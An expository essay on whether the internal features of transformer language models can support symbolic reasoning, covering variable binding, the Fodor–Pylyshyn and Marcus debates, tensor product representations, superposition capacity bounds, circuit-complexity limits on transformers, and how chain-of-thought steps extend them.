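# Can the interpretable internal features of language models support symbolic reasoning?

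## What symbolic reasoning requires and what a language model contains

Symbolic reasoning draws conclusions by applying rules to the form of expressions, regardless of what the expressions are about. Logic, algebra and computer programs work this way. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. Nobody writes rules of logic into it, but researchers in interpretability, who study what such networks compute internally, have found orderly structure there, including directions that represent concepts, features shared across languages, and representations of numbers that lie on curves. It is an open question whether this kind of structure can serve the same function as symbols in a program. Philosophers and psychologists debated a version of this question in the 1980s, about much simpler networks.

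### One rule and four requirements

A symbolic program might contain two facts, parent(Ann, Bob) and parent(Bob, Cy), and the rule "if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z".

To find a grandparent, the program takes the first condition, parent(X, Y), and searches for a fact of the same form. The fact parent(Ann, Bob) fits, so the program records X = Ann and Y = Bob. It then puts Bob in place of Y in the second condition, which becomes parent(Bob, Z), and searches again. The fact parent(Bob, Cy) fits, so the program records Z = Cy. Finally, it copies the recorded values into the conclusion and stores a new fact, grandparent(Ann, Cy). If it had started from parent(Bob, Cy), it would have needed a fact of the form parent(Cy, Z), found none, and dropped the values it had recorded. The procedure doesn't depend on who Ann, Bob and Cy are. Their names are symbols,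 which are discrete tokens that rules handle by their form, regardless of what they stand for.

The example shows four requirements. One is variables, such as X, Y and Z, that can take any value. Variable binding links a variable to a value so that the same rule can work with any value. The link has to last as long as the rule needs it, since the program sets Y during the first search and uses it in the second. It also has to change when the next query sets Y to somebody else.

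Symbolic reasoning also requires structure. The statements parent(Ann, Bob) and parent(Bob, Ann) contain the same symbols but cannot both be true. "Dogs chase cats" and "cats chase dogs" likewise contain the same words but mean different things. Cognitive scientists describe this structure using roles, which are positions such as subject and object, and fillers, which are the items that occupy them. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, point out that order matters in this way throughout the domains that people treat as symbolic: 4 − 7 is not 7 − 4, and "if P, then Q" is not "if Q, then P".

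Rules must also apply regardless of content. The grandparent rule works for people the program has no earlier record of, and even for invented names. Marcus (1998), in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, gives the example of a person who hears "if glork then frum", and then "glork", and can infer "frum" without knowing what either word means. Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan (2022), in *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?*, call a rule abstract when it refers to no specific inputs. By this definition, "map any input to itself" is abstract even in a system that accepts only *a* and *b*, but "map *a* to *a* and *b* to *b*" is not, because it names its inputs.

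In such a system the two rules produce exactly the same outputs, so the outputs cannot show which one the system uses. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues therefore warn that a model's success at a task shows that it has internalised a rule describing the task only if it would have failed without the rule. Experimenters rarely establish this. A network may give the right answer for an unfamiliar word simply because its vector for that word resembles its vectors for familiar ones.

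The last requirement is that derivations stay correct over many steps. A derivation is a chain of steps, each of which follows from earlier ones by a stated rule. A program with a record of who is whose parent can establish that one person is the ancestor of another a hundred generations later by applying one rule a hundred times, and the hundredth application is as reliable as the first. A system that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, completes a hundred-step chain correctly only about 37 per cent of the time. To complete such a chain correctly nine times in ten, it can make only about one error per thousand steps.

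### How a transformer processes text

Almost all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An unfamiliar word such as "glork" is split into a few familiar pieces. The model stores a vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each vector is a list of numbers, thousands of them in a large model. The model first replaces each token in the text with its vector, and all the later steps are arithmetic on these vectors.

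The arithmetic takes place in layers, often several dozen of them. At each token position there is a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer does this at each position:

new vector = old vector + outputs of the attention heads + output of the feed-forward network

Each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, so later layers can still use what earlier layers added. An activation is the vector the model has computed at a given layer and position.

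Attention heads are the only components that carry information between positions. A head reads the residual stream to compute a query vector for the current position, and a key vector and a value vector for that position and each earlier one. It compares the query with every key and turns the results into weights that add up to one. It then uses these weights to average the values, applies a linear step to the average, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. The feed-forward network then transforms the vector at each position separately.

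A head therefore selects its sources by what they contain. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) compares this to memory addressing in a conventional computer, because information at one position can direct attention to another. Consider the text "Ann is a parent of Bob. Bob is a parent of Cy." One head could record at the first "Bob" that Ann is Bob's parent. A head in a later layer, working at the second "Bob", could find the earlier occurrence of the name and copy that information over. Linking Ann to Cy would then take one more short step. A transformer could match the two occurrences of Y this way, but experiments are needed to determine whether trained models do anything like it. Even then, the head's weights could spread over several names and produce a blend, whereas the program's match either succeeds or fails.

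After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again. Each run has a fixed number of layers, so it has a fixed number of sequential steps. A model can get more steps by writing out a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning that comes before the answer and that the model can use as input.

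Developers produce all of this behaviour by training the network, not by setting it by hand. They show the network text, usually trillions of tokens according to Griffiths and colleagues, and adjust its weights (the numbers by which it multiplies its vectors) to improve its predictions of the next token. If the trained network contains variables and rules, they are patterns in its activations and weights. No part of the network is labelled "X" or "grandparent rule", so researchers have to find these patterns themselves.

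### Features, directions and the tools for finding them

The search usually starts from features, which are properties of the input that a model represents internally and a person can name, such as "this text is in French" or "this number is even". The simplest guess is that a network represents a feature as a linear direction, a fixed vector in activation space whose strength in an activation indicates how much of the feature is present.

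The linear representation hypothesis generalises this guess to the whole activation. In the form that McCoy and colleagues use, an activation h that encodes the concepts c₁ to cₙ is the sum of one vector for each:

h = e(c₁) + e(c₂) + … + e(cₙ)

Here e(c) is the vector for concept c. If e(dogs) is [2.0, −0.3] and e(jump) is [0.6, 1.8], the activation for "dogs jump" is their sum, [2.6, 1.5]. Many versions multiply each term by a weight, so that concepts can be present to different degrees.

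Studies of a model's internal features often use probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's activations. Researchers train it on activations from texts that have the property and texts that lack it, then test it on new texts. A good score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. A sparse autoencoder does not need a property chosen in advance. It is a second network trained to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which it learns during training. Researchers then try to name each direction by looking at the texts in which it is strong.

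Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in an activation. A researcher runs the model on "Ann is a parent of Bob. The parent of Bob is" and saves an activation from some layer and position. The researcher then runs the model on the same text with "Dora" in place of "Ann", replacing the activation at the same layer and position with the saved one. If the answer changes from Dora to Ann, the answer depended on information in that activation.

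The formula for the hypothesis does not represent the structure that symbolic reasoning needs. Addition ignores order, so e(cats) + e(chase) + e(dogs) is the same vector as e(dogs) + e(chase) + e(cats), and a model that represented sentences this way could not distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats". McCoy and colleagues connect this to what cognitive scientists call the binding problem, the question of how a network ties separate pieces of information together. Evidence that a model has a direction for "cats" therefore does not yet show that it has anything that could serve as a symbol. One repair keeps the formula but changes the concepts, with one vector for cats-as-subject and an unrelated one for cats-as-object. This requires a separate concept for every pairing of a word with a role, so 10,000 words and ten roles would need 100,000 concepts. Another repair computes the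 vector for each pair from a vector for the filler (here, the word) and a vector for the role, as tensor product representations do by multiplication.

### Fodor and Pylyshyn on systematicity

The same gap was at the centre of the dispute over connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) contrasts connectionism with Classical models, which it defines by two properties. First, complex representations have parts that are themselves representations, and the meaning of the whole depends on the meanings of the parts and their arrangement. Second, processes respond to that arrangement. For example, an operation might apply to anything of the form P&Q and produce P, however complicated P and Q are.

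Their example is a pair of machines that both infer A from A&B. The Classical machine writes expressions on a tape, and whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears, it writes P. The connectionist machine has a node labeled "A&B" whose activity excites a node labeled "A". The expression "A&B" on the tape literally contains "A", but the "A&B" node does not contain any part of the "A" node. The node labels are only for the reader, and swapping them would not change how the machine runs.

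Fodor and Pylyshyn base their argument from systematicity on this difference. Systematicity means that anyone who can handle some combinations of known parts can handle all the others. Nobody who understands "John loves the girl" fails to understand "the girl loves John". A person who had learned English from an enormous phrase book might well have such gaps, because one can memorise any entry without the others. The link between the two thoughts needs no further explanation if they consist of the same parts, but if each is a separate node, it depends on how the network happens to be wired. The argument also applies to inference, where Fodor and Pylyshyn held that minds do not have such gaps. A network of atomic nodes could infer P from P&Q&R but not from P&Q, or handle premises with one, three or five parts but not those with two, four or six.

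They also considered solving the problem with features such as John-as-agent, but objected that this fails when a thought has two clauses. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" and "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" both produce the features John-as-agent, Bill-as-agent, Mary-as-patient, Sally-as-patient, loving and hating. More specific features would distinguish the two sentences, but the number of features would then approach the number of sentences in the language. They cited the psychologist George Miller's estimate that there are about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

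Fodor and Pylyshyn want an explanation of systematicity. They grant that somebody could wire a network to be systematic, and that a network could implement a Classical machine outright, but they object that nothing in connectionist principles makes systematic networks any likelier than unsystematic ones. They also point out that a Classical machine must explicitly contain the structured data its rules work on, but need not store the rules themselves explicitly, since a designer can build them into the hardware. Failing to find a written-out grandparent rule inside a language model would therefore prove little. They add that a system with structured representations is Classical only if its behaviour depends on their structure.

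### Marcus on variables

A decade later, the psychologist Gary Marcus narrowed the question to one that we can test on a particular network. In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind* (first published in 2001), Marcus (2003) asks whether a network can learn a relation that holds for every value of a variable after training on only some of the values. A lookup table does not count as learning the relation, because it has no entry for a new case.

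The test case is copying, where the correct output is the same as the input. A learner is trained on 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, each paired with itself. When people are then given 1111, they answer 1111. Marcus trained a small network with one input node and one output node per digit, using only numbers ending in 0. Given 1111, it generally output 1110, which is consistent with the training data because no output there ended in 1.

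The cause lies in the standard learning method, backpropagation. It changes the weight on a connection by an amount proportional to the activity of the node that the connection comes from:

change in weight = learning rate × error signal × activity of the sending node

When the last digit is always 0, its input node has an activation of zero, so the weights on that node's outgoing connections do not change. What the network learns about the other three digits does not transfer to the last digit, because each output node's incoming weights are adjusted using only that node's error. Marcus calls this training independence. Even a network that had already learned to invert all sixteen four-digit inputs failed to extend copying to the digit that its copying examples had left out.

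Marcus accepts that networks can represent rules. A network that represents a whole variable with a single node, connected to the output with a weight of 1, copies every value of that variable and so implements an operation over it. On this account, a system must be able to distinguish variables from their instances, represent relations between variables, bind an instance to a variable, apply an operation to any instance, and learn such relations from examples. The opening chapter of the same book, *Cognitive Architecture* (Marcus, 2003), limits its criticism to multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that pass activity forward from input to output, and leaves room for designs that nobody had yet proposed.

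The transformer is such a design, and the argument does not apply to it unchanged. A transformer applies the same weights at every token position, so an attention head that learns to copy from one position can copy from others. Part of the problem remains in the vocabulary, because a token that never occurs in training gets no useful vector. Marcus's test, correct behaviour on values outside the range of the training examples, applies to a transformer as much as to any other learner.

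### The connectionist reply and the three positions

Connectionists rejected the choice between unstructured networks and copies of a Classical machine. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that researchers had already tried many times to build structured representations into networks, so structure could not be what divided the two camps. According to Griffiths and colleagues, critics of Fodor and Pylyshyn commonly answered either that specialised networks can be more systematic than Fodor and Pylyshyn had allowed, or that people are less systematic than they had claimed. The second answer has some merit, since people do let their knowledge of the world interfere with judgements of whether an argument is valid. However, it lowers the standard only for a model of the human mind and does not help someone who needs a correct derivation.

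The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky gave a more ambitious reply in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988). He proposed that the units of a network stand for properties finer than everyday concepts, and that the network computes by satisfying many soft numerical constraints at once. The result can look roughly like the application of hard rules, but it departs from them in detail because the network applies no hard rules. Smolensky called it "far from clear" that such models had the computational power for high-level tasks.

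Smolensky held that the representation of "coffee" varies with context, so the patterns for coffee in a can and coffee in a man are related but not identical. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied with the inference that turtles are slower than Ferraris because turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris. This is valid only if "slower than" is the same relation throughout, since two merely similar relations would not guarantee the conclusion. The grandparent rule likewise requires Y to be the same person in both conditions. Activations in a transformer do vary with context, so the vector at the first "Bob" differs from the vector at the second. An inference that depends on both being the same Bob works only if some component treats the two vectors as the same for the purpose of that inference.

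Three positions came out of this dispute. The eliminative position is that the success of neural networks allows scientists to drop symbols from the theory and explain behaviour by the network alone. Its defenders accept that a symbolic description may be a handy summary, though one group quoted by McCoy and colleagues calls such theories "occasionally useful but often misleading". The implementational position is that a network can behave like a symbol system only by having one inside it, in which case the network is the hardware and the symbols remain the explanation. Limitivism, which McCoy and colleagues trace to Smolensky and favour themselves, is the view that networks approach symbol systems in some limit and in practice only approximate them. McCoy and colleagues don't specify the limit, but more training, larger networks and higher numerical precision are among the candidates. The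 view is hard to refute until someone specifies which limit is meant.

The positions predict different patterns of error. If a model contains a working symbol system, replacing familiar names with invented ones should make no difference, and any remaining mistakes should come from outside the system, for instance from misreading the input. If it has no symbols, accuracy should depend on how closely a new case resembles the training data. A limitivist expects an intermediate case, in which a symbolic description captures the model's internal structure well but not exactly, and small deviations add up over a long derivation.

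In *The Algebraic Mind*, Marcus divides symbol manipulation into three hypotheses: that the mind represents relations between variables, that it has representations with recursive structure (phrases inside phrases), and that it distinguishes individuals from kinds. Each could be true without the others, which is partly why he avoids the words "eliminative" and "implementational", terms that go back to the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince. Similarly, a system could meet some of the four requirements without meeting the others. For example, a network that binds variables reliably might still go wrong partway through a derivation of a hundred steps.

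## Mathematical results on what vectors can encode and transformers can compute

Some questions about vectors and symbols have exact answers that do not depend on any particular trained model. We can use algebra to determine whether a vector can record who did what to whom. We can use complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, to prove limits on what a transformer can do, whatever its weights are.

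### Adding word vectors loses order

Suppose a model stores (2, 1) for "dogs", (1, 3) for "cats" and (4, 0) for "chase". Adding the vectors for "dogs chase cats" gives (2 + 4 + 1, 1 + 0 + 3), or (7, 4). Adding them for "cats chase dogs" gives (1 + 4 + 2, 3 + 0 + 1), which is also (7, 4), so no later component can determine from the sum which animal is chasing.

Transformers do receive information about order, because the model adds to each word's input vector a vector that encodes its position, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) explain in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*. But adding up the vectors in each sentence still gives the same total. If p₁ and p₃ stand for the first and third positions, one sentence contributes (dogs + p₁) + (cats + p₃) and the other contributes (cats + p₁) + (dogs + p₃), which are equal. The position vectors help only while each token keeps a separate vector.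 A transformer does keep one for each token, but it predicts the next word from the vector at the last position, so any information about the chase that affects the prediction has to reach that vector in a form that distinguishes the chaser from the chased.

### Tensor products keep roles apart

Tensor product representations, which Smolensky introduced in 1990, solve the problem by multiplying vectors before adding them. Each role has its own vector. To encode a structure, one multiplies each filler vector by every number in its role vector, then adds the results for all the fillers.

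Let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0.6, 0.8), and leave the verb aside for a moment. "Dogs" as subject becomes dogs times 1 followed by dogs times 0. "Cats" as object becomes cats times 0.6 followed by cats times 0.8:

dogs as subject = (2, 1 | 0, 0)

cats as object = (0.6, 1.8 | 0.8, 2.4)

dogs chase cats = (2.6, 2.8 | 0.8, 2.4)

The bar only marks where the first half ends. With the animals swapped, the code is (2.2, 3.6 | 1.6, 0.8), so the two sentences now have different vectors.

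Recovering a filler from the code is called unbinding. We multiply the first half of the code by one number and the second half by another, then add the results. These two numbers form the reading vector. The obvious reading vector for the subject is the subject role itself, (1, 0), which keeps the first half and drops the second. The result is (2.6, 2.8), which equals dogs + 0.6 × cats. It includes some of the object because the two role vectors are not at right angles, and their dot product is 0.6.

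The reading vector (1, −0.75) removes the leak, giving (2.6, 2.8) − 0.75 × (0.8, 2.4) = (2, 1), which is exactly "dogs". The reading vector is the dual of the subject role because its dot product is 1 with the subject role and 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 with the object role. The dual of the object role, (0, 1.25), gives (1, 3), which is "cats".

With fillers f₁, f₂ and so on in roles r₁, r₂ and so on, reading with a vector u gives

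f₁ × (r₁ · u) + f₂ × (r₂ · u) + …

Recovering f₁ exactly, whatever the other fillers are, requires a vector u whose dot product is 1 with r₁ and 0 with every other role vector. Such a vector exists for every role if and only if the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. The example above left out the verb for this reason. If the verb's role were (0, 1), the object role would equal 0.6 × subject + 0.8 × verb, so any u whose dot product with the subject and verb roles was 0 would also have a dot product of 0 with the object role. Three linearly independent roles require vectors with at least three numbers each.

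Independent roles guarantee exact recovery only if the code is exact. The dual vector (1, −0.75) has length 1.25, so it can magnify an error in the code by up to 25%. If the roles were so similar that their dot product was 0.99, the dual vector would have a length of about 7, and errors could grow about sevenfold.

The reading vector depends on the roles and not on the fillers, so it can return any word that has a vector, whether "dogs" or "glork". A rule with variables needs this property because it must apply whatever fills the variables. The scheme also needs far fewer vectors than a separate concept for every pairing would. Ten thousand words and ten roles take 10,010 vectors instead of 100,000. The same vectors encode every recombination of those words and roles, as systematicity requires. The algebra does not show that training produces such a code, so experimenters test for it by replacing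 a model's activations with vectors computed from the formula.

Nested structures can be encoded by multiplying again. In "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", one can bind John to the subject role, then bind the result to a role for the first clause. Treating the other names the same way makes Mary the object of the first clause and Sally the object of the second, which removes the ambiguity that Fodor and Pylyshyn found in features such as John-as-agent. But each level of nesting multiplies the length of the code by the number of roles. With 500 numbers per filler and ten independent roles, the code has 5,000 numbers. One level of nesting raises that to 50,000, and a second to 500,000. A residual stream has only thousands, so a model could not store deeply nested structures this way without compressing them.

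### How many features fit in one vector

Superposition is a form of compression that stores more features than there are dimensions. The feature vectors then cannot be linearly independent, so with any choice of reading vectors, some features still leak into the readings of others. This leakage is called interference, and a network can tolerate it if only a few features are active at a time.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, calculated how much room this takes. They assume the linear representation hypothesis, with m possible features and at most k of them active in any one text. They then ask how many dimensions are enough to read every feature to within a fixed error. The answer depends on the method of reading. Leaving out constant factors:

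- With a linear probe, which takes one dot product per feature, k² log m dimensions are enough, and the number can't be lower than (k² / log k) × log(m/k).
- With an unrestricted decoding procedure, k log(m/k) dimensions are enough.

The k² arises because small leaks add up. If k features are active and the total error has to stay below ε, it is enough to keep each leak below ε/k. The largest dot product between random vectors in d dimensions is typically around √(log m / d), and setting that equal to ε/k gives d = k² log m / ε². The lower bound is harder to prove because carefully chosen vectors might do better than random ones. Garg and colleagues show that when d is too small, every large group of features contains a pair that interferes. So there are many such pairs, and some feature has at least k others that all push its reading in the same direction. A text that activates those k features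 makes that feature's reading wrong.

The number of possible features appears only inside a logarithm, so going from 10,000 features to 100,000 increases k² log m by just a quarter. Storage space therefore does not rule out giving every word–role pair its own unrelated vector, although a model would still have to learn each one. Having more features active at once increases the required space much faster. For a million possible features, going from ten active features to twenty raises the linear formula from about 1,400 to about 5,500, and the formula for unrestricted decoding from about 115 to about 220. The theorems leave the constants open, so these figures are not predictions for a real model, but they show how the required space would grow if a model held more facts of a derivation in one vector and read them linearly. Attention heads begin by reading linearly, and Garg and colleagues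 prove that adding a bias and a simple non-linear step to the probe makes little difference.

The guarantees cover every combination of k features, including ones that never occur in real text, and a model that tolerates occasional misreadings might need fewer dimensions. Each feature's vector must be nearly at right angles to the other features' *probes*, as with the dual vector above. Two feature vectors can point in similar directions and still be perfectly readable, so the angle between them does not determine whether they interfere.

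### A family of codes, and what a list of features leaves out

Tensor products belong to a family of schemes called vector symbolic architectures. Each scheme binds fillers to roles, adds the bound pairs into one vector, and has a way to recover a filler. The schemes differ mainly in how they bind. Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations form the same products as the tensor scheme but add them in fixed groups, so the result is the same length as the original vectors. Pentti Kanerva's binary spatter codes combine strings of bits with the "exclusive or" operation. Vectors in both schemes don't grow with nesting, but unbinding from a vector that holds many pairs returns a noisy version of the filler, which the system has to match to the closest vector in a list of known ones.

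Another scheme in this family gives each role a matrix. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write the ordered pair (x, y) as Ax + By, where A and B are different fixed matrices. The reversed pair is Ay + Bx, which is generally a different vector. Attention already does something similar, since a head applies a linear step to what it copies before adding it to the residual stream. But the matrices in a trained head may discard part of the vector, and nothing guarantees that different heads use matrices that keep their outputs distinguishable.

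If models do bind like this, a catalogue of their features will be misleading. Suppose a layer adds to each token's vector a transformed copy of the previous token's vector:

new vector = own vector + A × previous token's vector

A feature such as "toxic content" now has two directions, v when the current token is toxic and Av when the previous token was. A sparse autoencoder trained on these activations would probably list both, turning m concepts into 2m entries. Wattenberg and Viégas call the duplicates echo features. The list does not identify v and Av as the same concept in two positions, because it does not include the matrix A that relates them. The duplicates could also mislead attempts to change the model's behaviour. A probe might detect toxicity along Av, but removing Av would not help much if the next word depends mostly on v.

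Wattenberg and Viégas use random, idealised features in their derivation and leave open whether real networks work this way. Either way, two models could have identical feature lists but combine the features with different matrices, or not combine them at all. Finding a feature for "dogs" and a feature for "subject" therefore does not establish that the model can represent dogs *as* the subject.

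### Programs compiled into transformers

A code that preserves structure is useless without a mechanism that acts on it. Older symbolic AI often used production systems, which consist of a working memory and a set of if–then rules called productions, such as the grandparent rule. The system repeatedly finds a rule whose conditions match something in memory and carries out its action, which changes the memory.

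Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, showed that transformers can run such systems exactly. They designed a programming language for productions and wrote compilers that translate its programs into transformers. The compilers set the weights directly, without training, so every component has a known function. They developed the language around a task whose symbols have no meaning, so that a network could not succeed by relying on familiar content. The language is Turing universal, meaning that it can express any program a computer can run, given enough memory and time.

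A compiled transformer is a working counterexample to the claim that the architecture itself rules out variables and rules. In the terms of the old debate, it is a clear case of the implementational position.

These results do not show that a model trained on text contains anything similar. Smolensky and colleagues state that their work concerns computability, not learnability. In Marcus's copying experiment, some weights would have made the small network copy the last digit correctly, but training with backpropagation did not produce them. Language models are trained to predict text, and many different sets of weights may do so about equally well, including some that rely on resemblance to familiar examples.

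### What a single pass can compute

Universality requires an unlimited number of steps, which a single pass does not provide. Complexity theorists express the resulting limit in terms of circuits, networks of simple gates without loops. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, and therefore the number of steps that must happen one after another.

TC0 is the class of problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve when their depth stays the same as the input grows and their number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial, such as n³ for an input of length n. A threshold gate counts how many of its inputs are 1 and compares the count with a fixed number. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in TC0 if it stores its numbers with a precision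 of order log n bits. Roughly, the largest operation in a layer is the weighted average over all positions, and threshold gates can compute such long sums at a fixed depth. Because the number of layers is also fixed, the total depth stays fixed.

These results depend on their assumptions. Earlier theorists had shown transformers to be Turing complete, but they assumed infinite precision and feed-forward networks of unlimited power. Others studied "hard" attention, in which a head attends only to its best match, and found that such transformers can't determine whether most of the bits in a string are 1. Precision of order log n, where n is the input length, lies between these extremes and is enough to point to any position in the input. Twenty bits, for example, can distinguish a million positions. With a fixed number of bits, a head could not attend evenly to an arbitrarily long text, because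 the weights would eventually round to zero. Real models do use fixed precision, but *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (2022) estimates that ordinary 16-bit numbers allow even attention over about a hundred million tokens, so the idealisation is reasonable. The limit comes from the transformer's fixed depth, and more precision would not lift it. *Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the bound to a number of bits that grows polynomially with the input.

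Deciding whether a statement follows from a set of facts and Horn clauses without variables is close to derivation itself, and is thought to lie outside TC0. A Horn clause is a rule of the form "if p and q and r, then s", with any number of conditions and at most one conclusion. For example, given the fact a and the rules "if a, then b", "if a and b, then c" and "if b and c, then d", deriving d requires first deriving c, which requires first deriving b. Longer sets of rules can have thousands of such dependencies. The problem is P-complete, which means that every problem in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, can be translated into it. Merrill and Sabharwal conclude that if TC0 is smaller than P, no transformer of the kind they study can decide all such cases correctly in a single pass.

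A network can sometimes follow a long chain of steps using far fewer layers than steps. Suppose a record lists one parent for each person, and the network must find someone's hundredth ancestor. It can first find everyone's grandparent, then use those links to jump four generations, then eight, and so on, reaching the hundredth ancestor in about seven rounds. The number of rounds still grows with the length of the chain, so a network with a fixed number of layers can trace only a limited number of generations this way. Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for arbitrary sets of Horn clauses.

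The limit applies to solving a problem correctly for every input, however long, so it doesn't rule out a large model that solves every instance of practical size in one pass. TC0 is also a substantial class. Merrill and Sabharwal construct a transformer that takes a description of any TC0 circuit and an input, then correctly evaluates the circuit on that input, which is an exact form of following instructions.

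### Whether the results of 2026 change the assumption

The limit on Horn clauses assumes that TC0 is smaller than P, which has not been proved. AI systems settled several famous questions in complexity theory in the autumn of 2026, but this was not one of them.

In October OpenAI published many manuscripts, including a proof that randomness adds nothing to computations with logarithmic memory. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow wrote in *Open No More* (2026) that none of these results brought P versus NP closer to a resolution. No title in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of the results in theoretical computer science and neighbouring fields, describes a separation of TC0 from a larger class. Later that month OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that no algorithm for satisfying logical formulas is substantially faster than exponential. Szeider notes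 in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) that every lower bound that assumed the hypothesis loses its basis. The TC0 results for transformers did not assume the hypothesis.

On 23 November both Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, as Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The theorem shows that circuits made only of additions and multiplications need more than polynomially many gates to compute a function called the permanent. To compute the permanent of a square grid of numbers, one takes every way of choosing one number from each row and column, multiplies the numbers in each choice, and adds the products. Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the same blog, that algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones, so the result doesn't separate the usual complexity classes. Such separations are hard to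 prove even for weaker circuits. According to *Majority and Torus Polynomials* (2026), a central challenge is still to prove that constant-depth circuits with gates for counting remainders cannot compute a majority vote, which a single threshold gate can compute.

One limit, on computing the permanent, has been proved without relying on a conjecture. Merrill and Sabharwal cite a 1999 proof by Eric Allender that the permanent lies outside TC0 when a very simple procedure generates the circuits for all input lengths. The 2024 result on precision places transformers in that version of TC0, so no fixed-depth transformer covered by the result can compute the permanent in a single pass for grids of every size. However, few people would ask a language model for a large permanent, and the limit on ordinary derivations still depends on an unproven conjecture.

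### How written steps raise the limit

The proofs above do not cover models that write a chain of thought. Writing a chain of thought lets a transformer derive conclusions from Horn clauses one at a time. In each pass, it can check all the rules in parallel, find one whose conditions are all established facts and whose conclusion is new, and write that conclusion, which becomes part of the input to the next pass. With n possible statements, the procedure finishes after writing at most n conclusions, and each pass needs only shallow computation.

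The gain depends on how many steps the model may write. Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey reports that a number of steps proportional to log n leaves the model within TC0. A text that short has only polynomially many possible versions, and a circuit can examine them all at once. With polynomially many steps, the model can solve exactly the problems in P, a theorem of Merrill and Sabharwal that *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) summarises. The model can then solve the Horn-clause problem at every size.

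Transformers probably cannot solve some harder logic problems in a polynomial number of written steps. Deciding whether an arbitrary logical formula can be true is NP-complete, so if P ≠ NP, no polynomial number of steps is enough for every formula. Fortnow, in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), sees no good approach to proving that P ≠ NP, and Aaronson puts the chance that it is true at 96 per cent. Conventional symbolic programs have the same limit. With enough written steps, transformers have no theoretical disadvantage on polynomial-time problems.

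Writing out steps also removes small errors in the model's activations. Tokens are discrete, so once a model has written "c", the next pass starts from the embedding of "c", without the small errors in the activation that produced it. If the token is wrong, though, later steps will build on it. The theorem about P guarantees that weights exist for which every step is right, but not that a trained model has such weights. Tests on long problems measure how often trained models' steps go wrong.

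## When a network counts as carrying out a symbolic algorithm

The designers of a compiled transformer know which program it runs, but a claim that a trained language model carries out a particular algorithm needs evidence. It takes separate evidence to show that the model's outputs agree with the algorithm, that its activations contain the quantities in the algorithm, and that the model uses those quantities to compute its outputs.

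### Behaving, containing and computing

Suppose a network has to add three digits, a, b and c. One algorithm computes s = a + b and then s + c. A network carries out this algorithm only if it computes s and then uses s to get the answer. Correct answers aren't enough to show this, because a network could store the answers for all thousand possible inputs in a table, and nothing inside it would correspond to s. Even if a probe recovers s perfectly from the activations, the network might calculate its output separately, without using s. The activations might even contain only a and b, since a linear probe can add two numbers itself.

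Griffiths and colleagues sort such claims using three levels of analysis that the vision scientist David Marr proposed. The computational level concerns the problem a system solves and its ideal solution. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and processes that approximate this solution, and the implementation level concerns how physical parts realise them. In Marr's example, aerodynamics explains why birds can fly, while feathers, muscles and bones explain how. For the adding network, "it computes the sum" is a claim at the computational level, and "it computes s first" is one at the algorithmic level.

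Logic can describe the problem a reasoner faces (the computational level) or the procedure it follows (the algorithmic level), and behaviour that conforms to logic doesn't show which description is right. Griffiths and colleagues argue that symbolic systems explain language models at the computational level, because the models learn from language, code and mathematics and approximate the systems that generated this data. At the algorithmic level, they ask for a new kind of evidence or a better understanding of how networks might implement symbolic systems, because networks built without symbols now also produce the behaviours that once supported symbolic accounts of the human mind.

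Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues argue that performance alone cannot show whether a transformer has learned symbolic rules, and their experiments on T5, a pretrained transformer, show how misleading it can be. In one task, T5 had to detect whether any letter occurred twice in a string. After training on ten letters, it was right at least 96 per cent of the time on ten others, as if it had learned a rule for all letters. The researchers then trained it on strings in which one set of letters always appeared with a repetition and the other set never did, and swapped the sets for the test. Accuracy fell to 10 per cent or less, which suggests that T5 had relied on which letters appeared rather than on whether any were repeated. Even when a tenth of the training examples broke the pattern, accuracy didn't rise above 30 per cent.

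T5 did much better when it had to write out a copy or a reversal of the string. It was right about three-quarters of the time after the same swap, even though its training included no exceptions to help it. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues suggest that when a model writes its answer step by step, it can use the text as an external memory, reading one position and writing one letter at a time. The model and its text could then form a symbolic system together, even if the model alone does not. This hypothesis fits the mathematical result that written steps extend what a transformer can compute.

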